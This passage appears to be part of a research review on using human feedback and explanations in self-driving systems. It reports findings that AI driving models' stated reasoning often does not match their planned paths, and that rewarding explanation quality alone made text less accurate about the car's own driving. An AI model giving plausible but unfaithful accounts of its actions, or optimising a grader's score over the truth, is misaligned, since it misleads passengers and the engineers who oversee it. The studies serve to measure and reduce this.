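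The Rater Feedback Score then compares a system's plan with the three rated paths at three and five seconds. Each rated path has a box of permitted error around it. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or faster, the box allows 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. The box shrinks at lower speeds, to half that size at walking pace. A plan inside the box gets the path's full score. Outside it, the score falls tenfold for each extra box-length of error. The plan keeps its best score from the three paths at each time, and the final result is the average of those two scores, with a minimum of 4.

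Suppose a path is rated 10, and a plan matches it at three seconds but is 9 metres ahead of it at five seconds. The error is 1.25 times the permitted 7.2 metres, so the score at five seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. If neither of the other rated paths gives a better match, the plan's final score is 7.8.

This scoring allows for several good answers, but it can misjudge plans. A plan that ends 7 metres beyond a path rated 10 can still get full marks, even if a pedestrian was 7 metres beyond that path. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that matches a path rated 1 scores the same as a plan that matches one rated 4. A safe plan can also get 4 if it is unlike any of the three paths the raters chose.

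Among the systems with detailed reports that Xu and colleagues compared in 2025, Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. UniPlan scored 7.779, HMVLM 7.736 and AutoVLA 7.556. These scores were only loosely related to how closely a system followed the human driver's path. WayNet, for example, was among the closest but scored well below most others.

Poutine used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in its reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA used closeness to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues see this as the main reason Poutine scored higher, though the two also had different training data. Poutine's lead shows that a policy can learn to satisfy raters on scenes it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence of better driving, because Poutine was trained on the same score used to test it. Waymo has released ratings for only the 479 validation segments, so the reward can't have drawn on many human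 judgements.

In this test the software plans once from a recording, and the car never follows the plan. The score can't show whether the car would correct a small error or add to it, whether the driver cutting in would have backed off, or whether a passenger would have felt safe. Xu and colleagues chose this kind of test because simulating realistic camera images takes too much computing. They checked that the score rose, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall, as they gave a model more relevant training, then more cameras, and then let it sample several plans instead of one. They did not check the score against crashes or passengers' reactions.

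### Labels without people

"Preference alignment" in the description of a driving system does not mean that anyone expressed a preference. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, train a policy on preference pairs without asking people to compare anything. Their labels come from recorded human driving and a rule-based score:

score = *N* × *D* × (5*E* + 5*T* + 2*C*) / 12

*N* stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, *D* for staying on the drivable area, *E* for progress, *T* for time to collision and *C* for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1. Since *N* and *D* multiply everything else, a path that gets 0 for either one scores 0 overall.

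For each scene, the policy proposes 1,024 paths. The preferred path is the one that best combines a high rule score with closeness to the human driver's path. The rejected path is the closest to the human driver's among those with a rule score below 0.3, so the pair teaches the policy to avoid paths that look human but are unsafe. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised the average score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100, while the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8.

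Yang and colleagues briefly describe VL-DPO, in which a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) chooses the better path. This reduces the need for human labellers, but the model's mistakes about driving end up in the labels.

| Work | What decides which path is better | New human judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trained raters' scores | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | An overseer's decision to take over | Yes with the students, no with the neural network |
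| Shang and colleagues | Rules and closeness to recorded driving | No |
| VL-DPO | A vision-language model | No |

Machine-made labels are cheap and consistent, and for some questions they are better than human ones. For example, software can determine whether two paths would collide more reliably than a tired rater can. But as Yang and colleagues point out, fixed rules often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car gives way at the right time, both of which affect passengers' trust. It would be sensible to use rules for collisions and traffic law, have people judge the manner of driving, and have people regularly check a sample of any labels a model produces. A carmaker may improve its cars with machine-made labels alone, but it would not be using customers' feedback.

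### The majority's taste

If 70 of 100 raters prefer the car to enter roundabouts briskly and 30 want it to wait for a longer gap in traffic, the Bradley-Terry model scores brisk entry 0.85 higher than waiting. It would learn the same difference if all 100 raters were unsure and each chose brisk entry 70% of the time. In the first case, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring path would enter every roundabout in a way the 30 patient raters dislike.

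Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned ranking of paths matches that group's ranking exactly. They also trained reward models on simulated crowds in which one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The models overrated paths that suited this group, but still scored safe paths above unsafe ones because all the simulated users agreed about safety.

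Nearly all the drivers in the Porsche commuting study chose to speed. A reward model trained on choices like theirs would learn to favour speeding, and adding more drivers like them wouldn't correct this.

To handle differences in taste, Lin and Brown propose a method that groups users by their choices, trains a separate behaviour for each group, and then trains a higher-level policy to select among these behaviours for a new task. When one group dominated the data, the method's normalised performance fell by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for methods that added a single learned reward to the task's own reward. The tests used simulated users and mostly simple simulated robots, so they don't show that the method would work with drivers.

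A carmaker could start by giving each person equal weight, instead of each label, so that the few drivers who intervene most don't decide how everyone's car behaves. This corrects for uneven participation, but the majority can still outweigh a minority with different preferences. To address that, the carmaker could report satisfaction separately for each group and, where groups want different things, offer a choice of driving styles or personal driver profiles. Pedestrians and cyclists don't contribute any labels, so reweighting customers' choices can't represent them.

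### High scores and bad driving

A policy that searches for high scores will also find paths that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose 1,000 candidate paths are equally good, and the reward model's errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring path will typically score about 1.6 points above average. The Bradley-Terry formula would then predict that about 83% of people prefer it to an average path, even though the two are equally good.

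Rule-based scores can cause similar problems. When Shang and colleagues trained a policy on the rule score alone, it scored higher on progress than one that also learned from human driving (85.9 against 84.0). But it scored lower on avoiding at-fault collisions (95.3 against 97.9) and on the overall rule score. They attribute this to aggressive driving by a policy that ignored what human drivers do.

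A good score on recordings is also weak evidence of how well the software will handle a whole trip. Shang and colleagues tested their full method on Bench2Drive, where the software drives a simulated car along short routes. It completed only 30.6% of them in time and without a traffic violation, slightly better than the best rival's 30.0%. Its score of 90.0 on NAVSIM might have led a reader to expect much more, but the two benchmarks differ in their roads and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

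The penalty for moving away from the original policy limits how far the search can go, but it also limits real improvement. A better remedy is to show people the new policy's preferred paths next to the old policy's and retrain the reward model on their judgements. Before release, the maker should test the policy on a measure not used in training, and include drives in which the car's errors affect the situations it faces next.

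### Keeping safety out of the trade

When a path gets only a single score, comfort can offset danger. Under the basic deductions in Waymo's rating scheme, a path with one safety problem loses 2 points and scores 8. A safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress loses 1 point for each and also scores 8. Training only on the total score therefore does not teach the policy to prefer the safe path.

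Gong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the safety label separate throughout training. Their method, PreSa, fits the policy to people's preferences while requiring it, on average, to make segments that people marked as safe more likely than those marked as unsafe. The weight on this requirement rises when the policy fails to meet it and falls when it succeeds, so the maker doesn't have to fix the trade-off between safety and preference in advance.

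Researchers tested PreSa with human labels on two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. People compared pairs of driving segments for how well the car completed the task, marked each segment safe or unsafe, and separately gave an overall preference. Human evaluators who didn't know which method produced each drive judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the overall preference alone. They also rated PreSa better at completing the task. The evaluation used ten drives from each of three training runs, so the eight-percentage-point gap in safety could easily be due to chance.

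Tests with computer-generated labels show more clearly the effect of separating preferences from safety labels. In one task, a simulated drone had to fly in a circle without breaking a safety limit. Flipping 20% of the preferences cut its task performance from 0.54 to 0.23, but its safety violations stayed within the limit. When 20% of the safety labels were flipped instead, performance held up, but violations rose from 0.72 to 1.2 times the permitted amount. A maker with a limited budget should therefore spend more on checking safety labels than on checking preferences.

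Training still needs the safety label even if pairs in which the preferred segment is unsafe are discarded. When Gong and colleagues removed those pairs, along with pairs in which both segments were unsafe, the policy failed to learn safe behaviour. The label doesn't replace a fixed safety limit either, because PreSa's condition applies on average, and evaluators still judged 15% of its drives to be unsafe. A separate check has to reject unsafe or unlawful paths after the policy proposes them.

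Raters can also say why they prefer a path. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested this with people and a car-racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their system first learns a simulator from recordings of past drives. A person then drives in this simulator for a few minutes, where going onto the grass does no harm. The system cuts the drives into segments and asks the person which of two segments they prefer and whether each is safe. It trains a reward model on the answers and uses that model to plan the car's actions in the game.

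The reason for a preference changes how strongly it counts. In one example weighting, a segment gets a label of 1 if it was preferred because the other was unsafe, and 0.75 if it was preferred for an ordinary reason. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of 1.1, and a label of 1 to the largest gap the model can produce. A choice about safety can therefore outweigh several choices about speed.

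Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the car drive significantly more safely or prioritise the kind of safety a person cared about, though this sometimes reduced performance or other kinds of safety. A car-racing game is very different from a public road, and in a fleet the weights could also reward exaggeration, because a rater who called every path they disliked unsafe would have more influence than one who admitted that a path was only slow. The maker would therefore have to check some of the safety claims against the recordings.

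## Using feedback to correct explanations

A carmaker can train explanations on people's judgements, much as it trains driving. It can ask passengers which of two messages they prefer or whether a message helped. But passengers can judge only part of what makes an explanation good. For example, when the car brakes beside the delivery van and shows "Slowing for a cyclist behind the van," a passenger knows whether they wanted a message just then, and whether it was too long or too vague. But even if a cyclist then rode out, the passenger wouldn't know whether the car had braked because of the cyclist.

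| What the maker can adjust | Useful feedback | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| When to explain | Questions passengers ask unprompted, messages they dismiss | The passengers |
| How much to say, and in what form | Choices between short and long, or spoken and written, versions | The passengers |
| Whether the content is right | Complaints about particular messages | Recordings of the drive and tests of the software |

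Tekkesinoglu and colleagues similarly divide the research into work on which tasks and situations call for an explanation, what information it should contain and how to communicate it. Drivers can give direct feedback on when they need an explanation. The simulator drivers who complained that their adaptive car didn't explain its speeds identified a gap that software tests would not have revealed.

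Complaints about content are also worth collecting, but only as leads to investigate. If a passenger taps "wrong reason" because they saw no cyclist, the maker can check that moment of the drive and may find that the cyclist was there. Approval is even weaker evidence, because a passenger has no reason to object to a false explanation that sounds sensible.

### Where the words come from

Some systems produce the explanation after they have planned the path. In *E3AD* (Tang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the car takes a command in ordinary language, estimates the passenger's emotion from the wording, finds the place they mean and plans a path. A language model then turns those results into a reply, which is a brief confirmation for calm passengers and more direct, time-critical guidance for agitated ones. This is a sensible way to adjust tone and length, but the language model receives the finished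 path without a record of what shaped it. It can therefore describe a turn correctly and still have to infer the reason for it.

A vision-language-action model can produce its reasoning before its driving path, but this order doesn't show that the reasoning affected the path. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a short text, such as "Nudge right to avoid the construction barriers", and then a path for the next six seconds. The part that generates the path receives both the text and the information from the images, so it can arrive at the same path whatever the text contains.

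Human annotators wrote some of the explanations NVIDIA trained on. They first watched the two seconds before a driving decision and marked the possible causes. They saw the next six seconds only after that, then chose the decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence using the causes they had marked. This order stopped them from explaining a manoeuvre by something that hadn't happened yet. AI models labelled most of the data by a similar procedure. However, both the annotators and the models were inferring why someone else had driven that way.

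In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from the drivers themselves. Thirty-five experienced drivers, five of them instructors, each manually drove a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. They explained their actions aloud as they drove, or when a researcher in the front seat asked after a manoeuvre. If talking would have been unsafe, an engineer tagged the event, and the driver explained it after the trip while watching a 15-second clip. This produced 2,050 explained events with matching video, motion and laser-scanner data.

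Annotators then labelled three kinds of content in each explanation. Perception is what the driver noticed, such as a light turning amber. Comprehension is what it meant for the driving, such as a need to slow down. Projection is what might happen next, such as the car behind failing to stop in time. Drivers covered all three in 59% of the explanations they gave on the road, where the median length was 13 words, compared with 19 for explanations given afterwards. A carmaker could use these figures as a rough guide to how much a short message can hold. For example, "Slowing for a cyclist behind the van" leaves out projection, which the four words "who may pull out" would add.

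The projection labels are less reliable than the others. On a shared sample, two annotators found projection in 72% and 60% of explanations, but a third found it in only 13%. A single annotator labelled about 85% of the events. The dataset also covers only one daytime route. When Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues trained standard language models to write explanations from an event's labels and motion data, the models' wording overlapped little with the drivers' own. Word overlap is a harsh measure, since there are many good ways to explain the same stop.

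NARRATE's main limit is that it contains people's reasons for how people drive, and a larger dataset would not change that. A car can learn from it to explain itself like a driving instructor, but the explanation might not match what happened in the car's software. An instructor's fluency would make a wrong explanation harder to notice.

### Does the path depend on the words?

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its path. Reasoning text can be functional without being faithful. To see whether the two improve together, they used 200 recorded scenes to compare NVIDIA's Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each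 fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

Reinforcement learning improved the sideways position of the path most reliably where it had also improved the text. But the path often got better where neither text fitted the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the older text. Better driving therefore did not guarantee better explanations. The comparison can't show whether the text steered the car, because a text can misdescribe the scene and still affect the driving.

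A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (October 2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's own reasoning with an edited version, and measured how far the new path lay from the original. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the remainder with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

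| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Path ended on the side named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 71 of 155 |

The percentages are shares of the camera-blanking effect. ORION's percentages come from a different set of scenes. The last column uses unedited text and includes only cases where that text specified that the car would go left or right.

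AutoVLA's text and path agreed on direction 89% of the time, so it looks the most trustworthy judging only by that match. But reversing the meaning of the text moved the path much less than deleting the text did. Most likely, the text and the path both follow from the images, so they usually match without one depending on the other. By contrast, changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text had a consistent effect on its path, but the path ended on the side named in the text less than half the time.

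Two things may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Their text often describes small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of where it started. Blanking the cameras is also a drastic change to compare against. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is a large difference when driving beside a cyclist. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving, which seems right for AutoVLA and ORION but is too sweeping for Alpamayo-1.5.

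For three of the models, they also took scenes where the text cited a particular object, erased that object from the video along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text no longer cited the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, erasing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's text from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same. A passenger who saw the text change with the scene would have had good reason to believe it, but would have been mistaken. The examples show that such mismatches happen, but they don't establish how common they are.

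*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at Uber, found that ORION's text affected its planned path regardless of what the text meant. In a simulator, ORION's text and actions agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and distance. The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and fed it back at every step of another drive. It shortened the planned distance over the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it.

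Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text in the same simulator. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead left it 20.1 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat effects of this size as an upper bound, because the model had never trained on simulated images and may have relied on text more than usual. Such extra reliance would help explain why its text had less effect on Manalu and colleagues' real recordings.

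### Rewarding agreement

When NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 by reinforcement learning, it included a reward for agreement between the model's text and its path. Software sorts the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, then extracts the intended action from the text and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if either differs or the software can't recognise a decision in the text.

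NVIDIA tried several combinations of rewards on a small version of the model. A separate AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.

| Rewards | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning grade and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
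| Reasoning grade, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows a risk of training explanations on ratings. Rewarding the text for its quality alone greatly raised the grader's scores but made the text a less accurate account of the car's own driving. This happened even though the grader had the camera image and a reference explanation, which a passenger does not have.

Adding the agreement reward fixed that fault, but an explanation can agree with the car's path without being faithful to the reason for it. If a false sensor reading makes the car brake and the text gives a cyclist as the reason, the reward is still 1, because both the text and the path have the car slowing and the comparison doesn't include the cyclist. A model can also earn the reward by fitting its text to a path it would have taken anyway.

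Someone who agrees with a car's stated plan may still disagree with how it drives. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) found in *Commit2Drive* that the speed decision in the text of MindDrive, an earlier model, contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames. On one simulated route, the text repeatedly described keeping to a slow or moderate speed while the planned path had the car accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

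To tie the plan to the decision, Zhang and colleagues trained their planner on every permissible speed decision in a scene, not just the one the expert driver took. If both slowing and keeping speed would be safe and legal, the training includes a path for each, and only the decision determines which one the planner should produce. Contradictions between decision and plan fell to 1.8% on ten test routes. When the researchers forced a different decision, the plan followed it at least 99% of the time. This is evidence that the plan depends on the decision rather than merely agreeing with it, but it covers only what the car will do, not why. The car also replans continually, and its actual motion still differed from the decision in 52.4% of frames. Since passengers feel the motion rather than the plan, a maker should check messages against what the car then did.

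#### Checking every step

Foutter and colleagues tried to make the reward stricter by checking the whole chain of reasoning. Their model describes the scene, gives a reason, selects a manoeuvre and then produces a path. The chain must pass all five checks in the table below. A faithful chain would pass them all, because each step would have come from the one before. But a model could also pass while working out its path directly from the images, so passing does not prove that the chain is faithful.

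Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled examples for each check. On a sample of 100 chains, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels and used it to supply the reward. For each check, the reward is the logarithm of the probability Pinocchio gives to the step being consistent. A probability of 90% lowers the reward by 0.1 points and a probability of 10% lowers it by 2.3, so one clear contradiction reduces the reward more than many small doubts do.

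| | Before reinforcement learning | Path accuracy only | Match with reference reasoning | Pinocchio and path accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the images | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Reason follows from description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre follows from reason | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
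| Path fits the reason | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

These results come from tests on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones. Pinocchio most improved the link between reason and path, but slightly reduced accuracy. It did worse than the rival reward at making the description fit the images, which was also among the checks it judged least accurately. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to Gemini's judgements. After training, nearly four in ten chains still failed at least one check.

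Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. The low scores are more informative than the gap, even allowing for the models' lack of training on AI-generated images.

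### A release rule with two scores

Passengers' ratings of explanations can rise while faithfulness falls, or the reverse, so a maker should measure the two separately before it releases new explanations. In this example, which uses invented figures, version A is already in the cars and version B is the proposed replacement.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, rated by passengers (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.1 |
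| Explanations that pass the faithfulness check | 90% | 78% |

For the faithfulness check, engineers take a random sample of messages from recorded drives. They confirm that the car did what the message described and that the named cause was there. Then they erase the cause from the recording and rerun the same software. If the message named a cyclist and the car brakes just as hard without the cyclist, the message fails, unless there was a second sufficient cause, such as a red light. A person has to review those cases, because the car would still brake if either cause alone were removed.

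The rule is to exclude any version that passes the faithfulness check less often than the current one, allowing for chance, and then to pick the most useful of the rest. Version B gains 0.6 points in usefulness but passes the faithfulness check 12 percentage points less often, so the maker rejects it. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real drop from chance. A drop this size is very unlikely to be luck with 500 messages from each version, but with only 50 from each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide about one time in ten.

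Training on approval alone would have favored B. If passengers compared the two versions' messages in pairs and preferred B's 65% of the time, a reward model would score B's style 0.62 higher, and training would make that style more common. More ratings would only make the maker more certain that people prefer B. Adding the two scores together would be no safer, because popularity could then offset false explanations, just as comfort can offset danger when a path gets a single score.

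B might have become more popular by always naming a definite cause. "Slowing for a cyclist" is more satisfying to read than "Slowing because the view is blocked", even when there is no cyclist. If passengers also liked B's shorter sentences and better timing, the maker can keep those, go back to naming a cause only when the evidence supports one, and test the result as version C. Besides any effect on trust, a wrong explanation spoils the next round of feedback, because passengers will judge the driving by a reason that wasn't the real one.

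### Waymo's Gemini assistant

On 29 July, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Waymo was introducing Google's Gemini as a voice assistant in its new Ojai taxis. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), dated 19 August, describes the assistant as operating "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver", the system that drives the car.

According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, riders can use the in-car assistant to change the temperature, ask about a nearby monument, and get journey information, general knowledge and what Waymo calls "Waymo education". They can also ask the car to pull over. Otherwise the assistant has no control over the car's movement or route, and it "does not have access to real-time driving data". It can therefore tell riders about Waymo's cars in general, but it has no basis for telling them why the car has just braked.

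In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong found a prompt of more than 1,200 lines for Waymo's then-unreleased assistant in the code of the company's app. According to Dataconomy (2025), the assistant was instructed not to explain, confirm, deny or speculate about particular driving actions. If a rider asked how it saw the road, it was supposed to answer that the Waymo Driver uses a combination of sensors, and not to speak as if it were driving. The released assistant may have different instructions, since the prompt is seven months older.

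An assistant with no driving data should refuse to explain why the car acted as it did, because any specific reason it gave would be invented. The rider beside the delivery van who asks about the braking would therefore get, at best, a general account of how the car detects cyclists. The question would still be useful to Waymo because it marks a moment when somebody wanted an explanation.

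## Testing what explanations do to trust

After checking its messages against the car's software, a carmaker still has to test how they affect passengers, who may ignore an accurate message or be reassured by a false one. A common experiment compares how much people trust a car that gives explanations with how much they trust one that doesn't. This shows which car people trust more, but not whether their trust matches what the car can do.

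### Designing the test

Every version of the explanation has to accompany the same driving. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), the car in the "with errors" condition had trouble handling a construction zone, responding to remote support and explaining itself clearly. This design suits a study of how people react to a car that performs badly in general, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Replaying one recorded drive with different messages solves the problem. The messages should also come at the same moments, because timing affects how people judge an explanation, according to earlier research summarized in *When2Talk* (2026).

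The test also needs situations that the car handles badly. If the car handles every situation well, more trust is always better, and a reassuring message will do as well as an informative one. In the invented results below, people watch the car approach equal numbers of situations it can and cannot handle, and choose whether to leave it in control.

| Share who leave the car in control | No message | Message A | Message B |
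|---|---|---|---|
| Where the car can cope | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Where the car cannot cope | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 75% | 53% |
| Gap between the two kinds of situation | 20 points | 20 points | 46 points |

Message A raises reliance by 15 percentage points in every situation. That would probably look like a success on a trust questionnaire, even though it makes people more likely to leave the car in control where it will fail. Message B lowers average reliance but is much better. The maker would need about 90 people per version, each judging one dangerous situation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in reliance from 50% to 30%.

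A large rise in trust can mean that an explanation calibrated trust or that it caused overtrust. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 64 people used a Level 3 car with either a basic or an explanatory display. The explanatory display raised trust by more than 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average person using it above roughly 92% of those with the basic one. People using it did not take over significantly sooner, but their steering deviated 58% less when they did, which is a real benefit. The dataset's description suggests that the display may have calibrated trust, but the rise could equally be overtrust.

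The maker should measure what people do, as well as ask whether they liked the message. Drivers can take over in a simulator, but passengers in a driverless car can't. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) instead gave 36 people in virtual reality buttons for communicating with the car or intervening. Spoken explanations produced slightly more trust than written ones, but the difference was not significant. A maker could use similar buttons and count a press before a real failure as good judgement, and a press during safe driving as undertrust.

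The wording also needs to be tested at different levels of the car's ability. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied both a system's reliability (100%, 75% or 50%) and whether people read a positive or negative description of it. This lets researchers see whether trust changes with the reliability or the description.

### Wrong explanations with identical driving

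In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) kept the driving fixed and changed only the explanation. In an online experiment, 232 people in the United States watched simulated clips, 10 to 30 seconds long, of an automated car dealing with hazards such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The explanation appeared on the dashboard and a synthetic voice read it aloud. Each person saw nine situations three times each, with a different explanation each time.

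The accurate message might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version had the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third had the wrong action too, such as merging to the right when the car was slowing down. The researchers later dropped three of the 27 situations because the car had driven imperfectly in them, for example by speeding.

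| Average rating (0 to 10, except reliance) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car in this situation | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The last row is surprising because the car drove identically in every version. Explanations that gave a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, and those that gave a wrong action lowered it by a further 0.8. Confidence was lower by about another 0.45 points when acting on the wrong message would have caused a crash.

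The share of people who chose to rely on the car also fell by about 7 percentage points for each extra point of danger they saw in the situation, and rose by about 6 for each extra point of difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own driving in hard situations. If a carmaker tested its old messages on quiet streets and its new ones at tricky junctions, any difference in reliance could therefore come from the locations as well as the messages.

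Since the car handled every remaining situation well, the wrong explanations made undertrust worse. Undertrust was already considerable when the messages were accurate, with people choosing the car only 37% of the time. The sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction. Participants watched the same clip three times, which made the message the obvious thing to judge, and they had nothing at stake. They were also young, averaging 23.6 years old. Every version included a message, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

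### How this contaminates feedback on the driving

Passengers who rate the driving lower after a wrong message may be reasoning sensibly, though they have no way of knowing how the message was produced. If it reports what the car detected, calling a pedestrian a cyclist reveals a detection error, and a car that makes such errors may well drive worse. If a separate language model wrote the message after the car had planned its path, the same mistake is weak evidence about the driving.

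The driving ratings that the maker receives partly reflect the explanations. Suppose the explanations name the wrong cause in 30% of stops beside parked vans and in 5% of stops elsewhere. If passengers react to a wrong reason as Kaufman and colleagues' participants did, their ratings of the driving will drop on average by about 0.44 points beside vans and 0.07 elsewhere. The maker might conclude that the car brakes badly beside vans and train the driving policy to brake later there, even though only the explanations were wrong.

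A reward model would learn the same error if raters saw the messages while comparing paths, so the maker should hide the messages from raters who are judging only the driving. It can't hide them from customers without removing the explanations, so it should store the message shown with each customer rating and exclude, or at least analyse separately, ratings that followed a message known to be wrong. It could also turn the messages off on a random sample of trips. If passengers rate the same manoeuvres differently on those trips, the explanations are affecting the ratings.

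The effect could also run the other way, with a persuasive message earning good ratings for bad driving.

### Passengers who hear the car's mistakes

A maker might try to avoid the damage by keeping its messages vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people who each took three virtual-reality rides of roughly four to five minutes in a Level 4 car. On one ride the spoken messages were vague. They called every vehicle a "vehicle", pedestrians "road users" and a red light a "traffic sign", which hid any detection errors. On the other two rides the messages were specific, and some contained errors, such as calling a car a van. One of 22 messages was wrong on one ride, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The errors never affected how the car drove.

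| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers did not feel safer with vague messages than with specific messages that were nearly always right. Specific messages that were wrong half the time made passengers significantly more anxious than either alternative, and made them feel less safe than the mostly accurate ones did. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more with the half-wrong messages than with the vague ones, but the difference between the two specific versions could be due to chance. Omeiza and colleagues infer that passengers may tolerate errors without wanting control, but the evidence for this is limited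 because it comes from one question put to 39 people who had no means of taking over.

Each version also used a different route through the same simulated town, so the driving was similar but not identical. Five passengers complained of aggressive manoeuvres on the half-wrong ride, compared with one on the vague ride. The messages may have influenced how they judged the driving, as they did for Kaufman and colleagues' participants, or that route may have contained sharper manoeuvres.

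Passengers disliked vagueness for other reasons. Seven complained about the timing of the vague messages and six found them unintelligible. One, however, thought general words made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because it was never wrong. This is the danger for calibration, because a car that misidentified half of what it saw would seem just as competent as a good one if all its messages were vague.

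### When inconsistent alerts left trust unchanged

Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) got a different result with lights and symbols in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* They put 61 drivers in a simulator for a 35-minute motorway drive in a highly automated car. A strip of lights around the cockpit was green in normal driving and turned orange, with a sound and a symbol, to signal that the car had detected a potential problem it could manage. The alerts were always right for about half the drivers. The rest had four false alerts during an empty stretch of driving and two missed alerts, in which the light stayed green as the car slowed for a truck and a deer.

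The researchers also made the car drive badly. The lane markings disappeared and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres, near the start for half the drivers and near the end for the rest. At the very end, everyone received an unexpected request to take over.

Compared with ordinary driving, the zigzag lowered trust by 17 points out of 100 when it came early and 26 when it came late. An early zigzag also seemed to limit trust for the rest of the drive. False alerts lowered drivers' sense of understanding the car by 16 to 25 points but did not significantly change their trust. Manchon and colleagues conclude that the car's performance influences trust far more than its feedback does.

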